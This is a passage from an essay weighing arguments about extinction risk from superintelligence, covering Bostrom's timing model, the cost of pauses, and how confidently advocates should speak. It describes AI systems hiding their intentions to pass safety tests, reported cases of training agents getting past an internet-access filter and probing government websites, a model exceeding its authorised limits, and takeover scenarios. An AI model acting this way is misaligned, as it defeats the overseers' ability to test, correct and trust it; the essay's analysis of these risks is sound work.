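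Yudkowsky and Soares could reply in two ways. They could say that we would learn from something other than weak AI systems, such as better theory or cleverer researchers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the world through the transition. Or they could say that delay would make the eventual system safer even if nobody could test it. In the example, if work done during the delay cut the risk from 20% to 5%, waiting would yield +2.5, compared with −12 for building now. But both replies assume that alignment is tractable, so the more hopeless the pessimists make it sound, the weaker their case for a temporary pause.

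Optimists have a related difficulty, because if present systems teach us a lot, time to study them should be valuable. They can answer that developers learn by building and releasing the next system and would learn little by stopping. Bostrom partly agrees. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself to examine. He therefore favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing that system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to full use.

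Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on how good the tests are. In one of his models, a new system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Its chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. One pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and two lower it to about 12%, even before any further safety work. But if the system behaves like Bensinger's general and hides its intentions until it can win, it will pass however dangerous it is, and we will learn almost nothing from the passes.

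### Whether there is only one attempt

Barnett and colleagues don't see why there should be a sharp line between the time before AI could take over the world and the time after. They argue that there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that powerful. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect AI to become much safer the way cars and planes did, with engineers releasing one version after another and fixing what went wrong. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer than the last. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice and correct problems.

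Collier also expects more than one shot unless take-off is abrupt. She points out that even the scenario in "AI 2027" has several competing AIs that grow more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people plenty of chances to catch them.

Bensinger denies that a gradual take-off would help much. He compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also says that the story in the middle of the book, about an AI called Sable, describes a gradual take-off, in which AI stalls at around human level and still wins. Collier reads the same chapters as a story in which fast take-off plays a major role. Two careful readers, one of whom works with the book's authors, disagree about this, which suggests that the book is unclear.

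Some of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky alternates between saying that we must get alignment right on the first *critical* try and that we can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Barnett and colleagues are right that gradual progress gives people more practice, but it doesn't give them a second chance if an AI that can kill everyone decides to do it. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the practice has to be good enough before the danger arrives.

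How much people should worry therefore depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody has tested it there. Someone who argues that safeguards will fail because the dangerous situation differs from the tests has to say which differences matter and why they would break the safeguards. Shlegeris agreed that one difference is especially worrying, that an AI might be secretly acting against its developers.

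Yudkowsky answered with an illustration in which two dozen things change between the stage where we can watch an AI fail and the stage where its failure kills us. Researchers see early signs of 12 changes and imagine another six, but the last six take them by surprise. He is sure that this would be fatal, but that depends on how likely each surprise is to defeat the safeguards, which he doesn't estimate. If each has an independent 10% chance, humanity survives all six 53% of the time. At 1% each, it survives 94% of the time, and at 50% each, less than 2%. The illustration shows how a competent and careful effort could still fail, which is enough to justify worry at moderate credences. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky would have to show that each surprise is very likely to be fatal.

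The pauses of 2026 offer a little evidence about how correction works in practice. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, according to OpenAI, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

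Barnett and colleagues can fairly cite these events as an example of the middle of their continuum. The agents could break into a company but could not prevent anyone from switching them off. The developers saw the problem, stopped and worked on it, as engineers do with any other technology. The pauses also show that a company facing fierce competition will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts it, which many pessimists had doubted.

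Pessimists can point out that an agent evaded its restrictions again only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the company's fixes in August had not solved the whole problem. Both times, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, and stopping afterwards works only while the AI is too weak to make the damage permanent. Optimists might answer that questioning a chatbot is a much milder offence than attacking a company. To tell who is right, we would need to know whether such failures become rarer and milder as the models get stronger, or whether each repair is followed by a new kind of failure. A few months of incidents can't settle that, and none of them involved an AI that could have defeated human efforts to stop it.

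### What delay costs

Waiting to build superintelligence can also do irreversible harm, because people it might have saved will die in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper is the fullest statement of this objection. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, but he prefers the comparison to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

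He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. By this measure, even a pessimist who puts the risk at 95% should prefer launching now to never launching. The threshold depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%.

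Of course, we could also launch later, when the risk is lower. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk starts at *p* and falls at a steady rate *r*, people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one, and the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting in his figures for the death rates (1/40 and 1/1,400) gives these waiting times:

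| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, too many people die before waiting does much good.

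The model also implies that if the risk of killing everyone falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, however high it was at the start. Few people would find that risk acceptable at the end of a safety programme.

Bostrom gets this result by counting only the interests of people who are alive now. In 2002 he had pointed out that extinction is far worse if we also count future generations, who would lose everything and gain very little from an earlier launch. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. So most of the gap between a few percent and 97% comes from a moral assumption, not from any fact about AI. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that it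 leaves out important factors, and he appears to have told a reader that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bensinger has good reason to be alarmed, but Bostrom's paper does refute the idea that waiting does no harm. Bensinger says that if your family were about to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, you would stop them. He grants that you might let them board if it were the last plane out of a war zone, though you would be desperate to find another way. Someone with a fatal illness is already in a similar position to a family in that war zone, unlike a healthy 25-year-old. Bostrom therefore thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than people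 who are comfortable. He says it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if people came to expect effective anti-ageing treatments within a few years without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

A halt may also be hard to lift. Among the many ways Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong, several would outlast the pause itself:

- Governments that enforce it might build a strong apparatus of control and move towards totalitarianism.
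- An exemption for national security might shift AI into military hands, with less oversight and a greater danger that a few people use it to seize power.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.
- A short moratorium might harden into a permanent ban, even if nobody ever declares it permanent.

Nick Bostrom compares the danger of indefinite delay to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but always finds a reason to wait another minute. His 2002 paper used the term "crunch" for an outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose the chance of developing much further, and classed it as an existential catastrophe. Too much caution could therefore also be an irreversible error, if it led to such an outcome.

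How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who pauses. A company that stops while it is ahead, roughly as OpenAI did in 2026, can't stop the whole world for long, because its competitors will catch up. A strictly enforced international ban could last much longer because no one could continue the work anywhere, so the most effective kind of pause is also the most likely to become permanent.

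The argument for caution still stands, but it has to include the chance that a pause never ends. In the earlier example with a 5% risk and a perfect test, a permanent pause would lose us the 10 units for good. Waiting is still better than building now as long as the chance of that is below about 32%. Most people would probably put it lower for a two-year pause with agreed conditions for ending it, but they might not for a global ban with no end date. An advocate who says "we can always build it later" should explain who will have the power to lift the ban and what they would need to see first.

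### Pascal's mugging

If the loss is large enough, the argument seems to justify precautions against almost anything. In the example, the break-even risk was 9% because the loss was 100 units. If the loss were a billion units, the break-even risk would be one in a hundred million. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. However little Pascal believes him, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but they don't agree on what is wrong with the calculation.

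Advocates can reasonably answer that the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median of 3%, and many advocates give 10% or more. People routinely take precautions against risks of this size without raising any philosophical problem. In the original example, the loss was also only ten times the gain.

But this answer depends on the arguments for those probabilities. An advocate who tells LeCun that he should support a ban even if the risk is below 0.01%, because the future might contain trillions of people, sounds like the stranger. LeCun could use the same argument against her. If the future is that valuable, then a tiny chance that the ban becomes permanent, or leads to a lasting dictatorship, also carries an astronomical expected loss. When the stakes are vast on both sides, multiplying them by tiny guesses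 gives no guidance, so we have to return to the evidence about alignment and take-off to judge which danger is more likely.

### Uncertainty is not safety

Critics also make the opposite mistake. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical new technology. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that people were still right to go ahead with fire. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that we should proceed with AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarized this argument as saying that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine.

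Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. The base rate of starships killing humanity is zero only because none has ever come. For AI, one person can point out that no major invention has wiped out humanity, and another can reply that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't make the starship safe either. A lack of proof that it is dangerous also doesn't mean that the danger is zero. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

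This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from ignorance. It is less fair to Cowen's other point that destruction is easier to describe than survival. "Boom!" is a complete story, whereas a good future involves millions of adjustments that nobody can list in advance. People who spend years describing disasters may therefore come to find them too probable. This is a reason to lower a high estimate of the risk somewhat, but not to zero.

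Alexander himself goes too far when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. His point about the aliens, that you can't get probabilities by counting possibilities, also applies to "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", which is only one way to divide up the possibilities. He reached his own 33% estimate for extinction by thinking about the question, not by splitting the probability evenly between two outcomes.

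Cowen's premise can even support the opposite policy. Suppose one person knows that the risk from superintelligence is 5% and that no research can change or predict the outcome. In the earlier example, she should build now and get 4.5. Another person also says 5%, but because he doesn't know how hard alignment is. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it is easy, with no risk, and a 20% chance that it is hard, with a 25% risk. If he could find out which by waiting, he could build in the easy case and stop in the hard one, and would get 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6. Both give the same probability, but the person who knows less has more reason to wait if he can find out more. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the forecasts are therefore, if anything, a reason to want better tests before anyone builds superintelligence.

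### What the reply can't do for a high credence

In the example, the right decision is not to build now whether the risk is 20% or 95%, so we can't infer from the decision which figure is correct. People insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, but the size of the possible loss doesn't make a fire more likely.

The probability someone assigns to catastrophe does affect what she should want after refusing to build superintelligence now. At 20%, she should want a pause with good tests and a clear way to end it. At 95%, she has little reason to run tests that she expects the system to fail, and should simply want nobody to build it. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Irreversibility and a modest probability of catastrophe don't justify that treaty on their own.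 Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the risk will stay very high for a long time, or that no test available in the next few years could detect when it has fallen.

Bensinger told Shlegeris that agreement on matters such as monitoring computing power and being able to slow down is overwhelmingly more important to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions, but replied that the book's central claim was much stronger and that the book had failed to justify it.

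## How confidently to speak in public

If a 20% risk is already enough to justify caution, advocates need a reason for telling the public that everyone will die. Some say it because they believe it. An advocate who puts the risk at 95% would mislead people by saying 20%. But if her evidence supports only 30%, she is overconfident even though she is honest. Another advocate might have a sensible estimate of 20% but mislead the public by announcing that we are all doomed, because he thinks it will get people to act.

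Honesty seems to require at least that listeners learn roughly how probable the speaker thinks the outcome is and what that estimate depends on. Both are hard to convey in a short message. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the "if" but omits "using anything remotely like current techniques" and Mowshowitz's "probably".

### The case for bluntness

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised the organisation to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility by staying close to what politicians already consider respectable. MIRI declined, for three reasons. It said that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, so somebody should state it plainly. It thinks audiences are numb to ordinary politics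 and know when someone is manipulating them. And it doubts that anything less than the full message will persuade governments to take such drastic measures.

The first reason is partly about honesty, since people who water down their beliefs give listeners the wrong idea of what they think. The other two are predictions about what persuades people, and MIRI admits that it is fairly new to this work and very likely making some mistakes.

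The strategy is less careful about the difference between believing something and its being true. It often says "we believe", but it also says politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they come to understand a "central truth", that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. A senator who follows the whole argument and puts the risk at 10% has still understood it. The claim also depends on the word "misaligned". Someone could accept that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and still expect companies to build an aligned one.

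MIRI planned to publish a short book for the public and put the nuance in a detailed online reference. This is reasonable as long as the book doesn't mislead people who read nothing else. Most readers will never open the reference, so the book should include any conditions that change the meaning of its claim.

Bluntness does make it easier to disagree, since critics can only dispute a number that someone has stated. The first reader to comment on the strategy praised its candour and replied just as bluntly, putting the chance of doom this century below 20% if there is no global pause, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to believe it was 80% or more.

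Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly in how they talk about it. One of his examples is telling an official that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, when the speaker's real fear is superintelligence. Another is saying "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. Someone who did think the chance was small could honestly use the same words. A hedge misleads when it expresses more doubt than the speaker has, so Soares's argument gives no reason for someone with a credence of 20% to sound as confident as someone with 95%.

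There is little evidence on whether bluntness works. Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports, to talk openly about extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. Soares concluded that people get suspicious when someone who fears extinction asks for an annual report. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

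He found the reactions to his and Yudkowsky's book more encouraging. Of about seven national security professionals they approached before publication, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. The praise suggests that some serious people will listen to a blunt message, but it is weak evidence of how legislators will vote.

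Speaking with conviction also makes it easy to exaggerate how many people agree. In the discussion under his post, Soares said that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small. One reader replied that the AI researcher Quintin Pope had put it at around 1%, and another had met educated sceptics whose estimates were that low or lower. A third found it annoying when people treat a contentious claim as obvious. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious, and he accepted in his post that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. He wanted people to stop sounding hesitant about the danger itself merely because they were unsure whether the risk was 25% or 90%.

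Another reader noticed that his good examples were in the first person, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while the bad ones pressed the listener to agree. Adding the two words "I think" makes it clear to the audience that they are hearing a belief, which they can weigh against other people's.

### What the strongest claim may cost others

MacAskill worries that the most extreme message makes people dismiss the rest of the field. He once failed to persuade a philanthropist to start funding AI safety, even though this person took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the field's funding. The philanthropist was not persuaded because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that impossible and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was a large part of the reason.

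The story is a single case, and the explanation is a guess. The story is also mainly about the remedy, since a proposal to halt AI would presumably have annoyed the philanthropist just as much if Yudkowsky had put the risk at 20%. MacAskill is undecided about whether the book's message does more good than harm. He wants people to pursue many partial measures at once, and he fears that readers will conclude that only a global ban matters.

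A strong claim can also attract people who don't accept it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* describes the book's thesis as unpersuasive and its last part as pretty bad, but calls the first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience and happily recommends the book. The same book can put off a philanthropist and draw in other readers, and nobody has counted either group.

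If MacAskill is right about the damage, Yudkowsky has reason to state the conditions carefully, say that many colleagues disagree, and keep his estimate of the risk separate from his preferred policy. It wouldn't follow that he should say something he doesn't believe.

### Retreating to a modest claim

When Bensinger appeals to the weaker claims, which matter most for policy, he can seem to be shielding the book's stronger claim from criticism. Shlegeris thought it was fair for reviewers to judge the claim the book made.

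Critics sometimes accuse advocates of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim, defending only a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one once the critics have gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the tactic after a type of medieval castle whose occupants retreated from a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard (the bailey) to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. It isn't a motte and bailey if different people defend the two claims, or if the speaker openly gives up the bold one.

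Bensinger's reply to MacAskill partly resembles a motte and bailey. MacAskill attacked near-certainty, and Bensinger answered with an argument for at least a 10% chance of ruin, while MIRI's leadership went on saying "upward of 90%". That argument didn't address MacAskill's objection, but it wasn't a trick, because Bensinger defended the bolder claim in the same post, where he said that a gradual take-off would hardly improve the odds of survival. He also paraphrased a view that humans with weak AI helpers would make "basically none" of the progress needed on alignment. And he told Shlegeris that it was entirely reasonable to criticise the claims the book had emphasised, which someone relying on a motte and bailey would want critics to overlook.

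An advocate would be wrong to treat MacAskill's support for monitoring computing power as support for a ban with no end date, because such a ban depends on the bold claim. Appeals to authority can mislead in a similar way. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories don't. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the whole subject silly, and Soares uses it only to show that there is "a real issue". But Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the risk at 10–20%, all things considered, so he disagrees with a speaker who cites him in defence of 95%.

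Bensinger also complained, fairly, that most of the roughly hundred thousand people MacAskill's review reached on X wouldn't guess how much the two sides agreed on. He said he would have felt dramatically better about the review if it had included one sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Critics who attack the bold claim in public should say what they think of the modest one, or readers may assume they reject both.

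Shlegeris thought that when a critic gives a reason why things will probably be fine, people at MIRI often mistake it for a plan meant to guarantee that outcome. He advised responding to the plain meaning of a critic's words, and being very careful about responding to what the critic might be trying to signal. Bensinger accepted that he should have set out the tensions he saw in MacAskill's position and asked which way MacAskill would resolve them, instead of guessing.

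### Amodei on "doomerism"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei tells people who discuss AI risk to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his account, the issue then became polarised, and by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer.

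This resembles MacAskill's worry on a larger scale, and it is just as hard to check. Amodei also suggests that regulation failed because AI could generate trillions of dollars a year and governments find it very hard to restrain anything so lucrative. That would have been true even if everyone had spoken politely. SB 1047 would have required little more than reports, and it also failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they think it could save us, so they don't regard doom as "inevitable". A belief in doom fulfils itself only if it persuades people to give up, and the "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to persuade people to act. The criticism applies better to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that survival was "unattainable".

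Amodei makes a stronger criticism of the conditional argument itself. Pessimists reason that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek it everywhere. He says they mistake a vague argument about incentives for definitive proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. He prefers a more modest argument, that training produces many strange behaviours, some persistent and destructive, which nobody needs to predict in detail for the argument to hold. For instance, an AI might conclude that it is inside a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else.

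His own handling of uncertainty is mixed. He lists ways he could be wrong, including that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects. He wants limited rules now and stronger ones only if evidence of danger appears, and he adds that an honest search must be able to find evidence of safety too. But after saying that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", he calls humanity's odds good and misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", without giving a measurement. The estimate he gave a few months earlier, a 25% chance of things going really badly, is more informative.

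Amodei sounds much surer about politics. He calls stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and he can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. This forecast about governments deserves the same caution as a forecast about AI. It also suits him, because his company makes its money by building AI. Quartz read his essay partly as "a positioning statement", while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei's direct experience of how AI systems misbehave is a reason to listen to him about training, but it doesn't give him similar authority on whether rival governments could agree to slow down.

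### Standards for stating uncertainty

Words like "decent chance" and "good odds" mean different things to different people. In his review, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Shlegeris took this as a sign of serious alarm and thought MacAskill's figure was maybe 5%. Bensinger thought it might be a polite way to describe a risk of one in 10,000, which is 500 times lower. Much of the quarrel would have been prevented if MacAskill had given a number.

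The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. Since 2010, its guidance to authors has defined "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. By those criteria, almost any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would get a low confidence rating, because the evidence is indirect and experts disagree widely.

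Advocates shouldn't use a confidence rating to excuse an extreme number. Someone who says "95%, with low confidence" because her reasoning may be flawed should already have lowered the 95% to allow for that. She can then use the rating to show how easily new evidence might move the figure.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, has dealt with disagreement by describing it. Its first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood was modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. This is a fair picture of the field, but an individual advocate who describes the disagreement still has to say where she stands.

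*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would, among other things, match the strength of each claim to its support, label conjecture as conjecture, keep a list of their assumptions and known unknowns, and say what would make them revise a conclusion. The requirements depend on how a claim will be used. For exploratory work, researchers would mainly have to label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. To use a claim to justify a government decision, they would normally have to follow the whole code, including an independent attempt to prove the claim wrong.

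A forecast of extinction looks exploratory, but MIRI uses its forecast to argue for a worldwide shutdown, which is about as large a decision as governments could make. However, Navaie wrote the code mainly for claims that a system is *safe*. He wants researchers to treat those claims as false until they survive hostile testing, because false reassurance could be catastrophic. Advocates can reasonably say that a warning needs less proof than a reassurance. This helps them justify precautions on weak evidence, but they still shouldn't present that evidence as strong.

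Navaie also checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine had a real discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and ten are too few to describe the field. In a separate audit of eight papers, he found almost no structured accounts of uncertainty. Researchers seem much more willing to admit in prose that they could be wrong than to work out how much that possibility should weaken their claims.

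### One sentence, rewritten

"Superintelligence will kill us all" has no condition, no probability and no reason, and it gives no hint of what would change the speaker's mind. An advocate whose credence is 30% might say this instead:

> If a company builds superintelligence in the next ten years with methods like today's, I think there is about a 30% chance that it will kill everyone, though many researchers think the risk is much lower. Training already produces AIs that break rules in ways nobody intended, and a smarter one might hide this from our tests. I'll raise my estimate to about 40% if next year's agents still break out of kinds of tests they weren't trained on, and lower it to about 15% if they don't.

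The last two figures mean she must put the chance of a break-out at about 60%, since 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% is 30%. An advocate whose estimate is 95% can use the same form and be just as blunt, giving her own figures and reasons. If either has only ten seconds on television, she should say only the first sentence.
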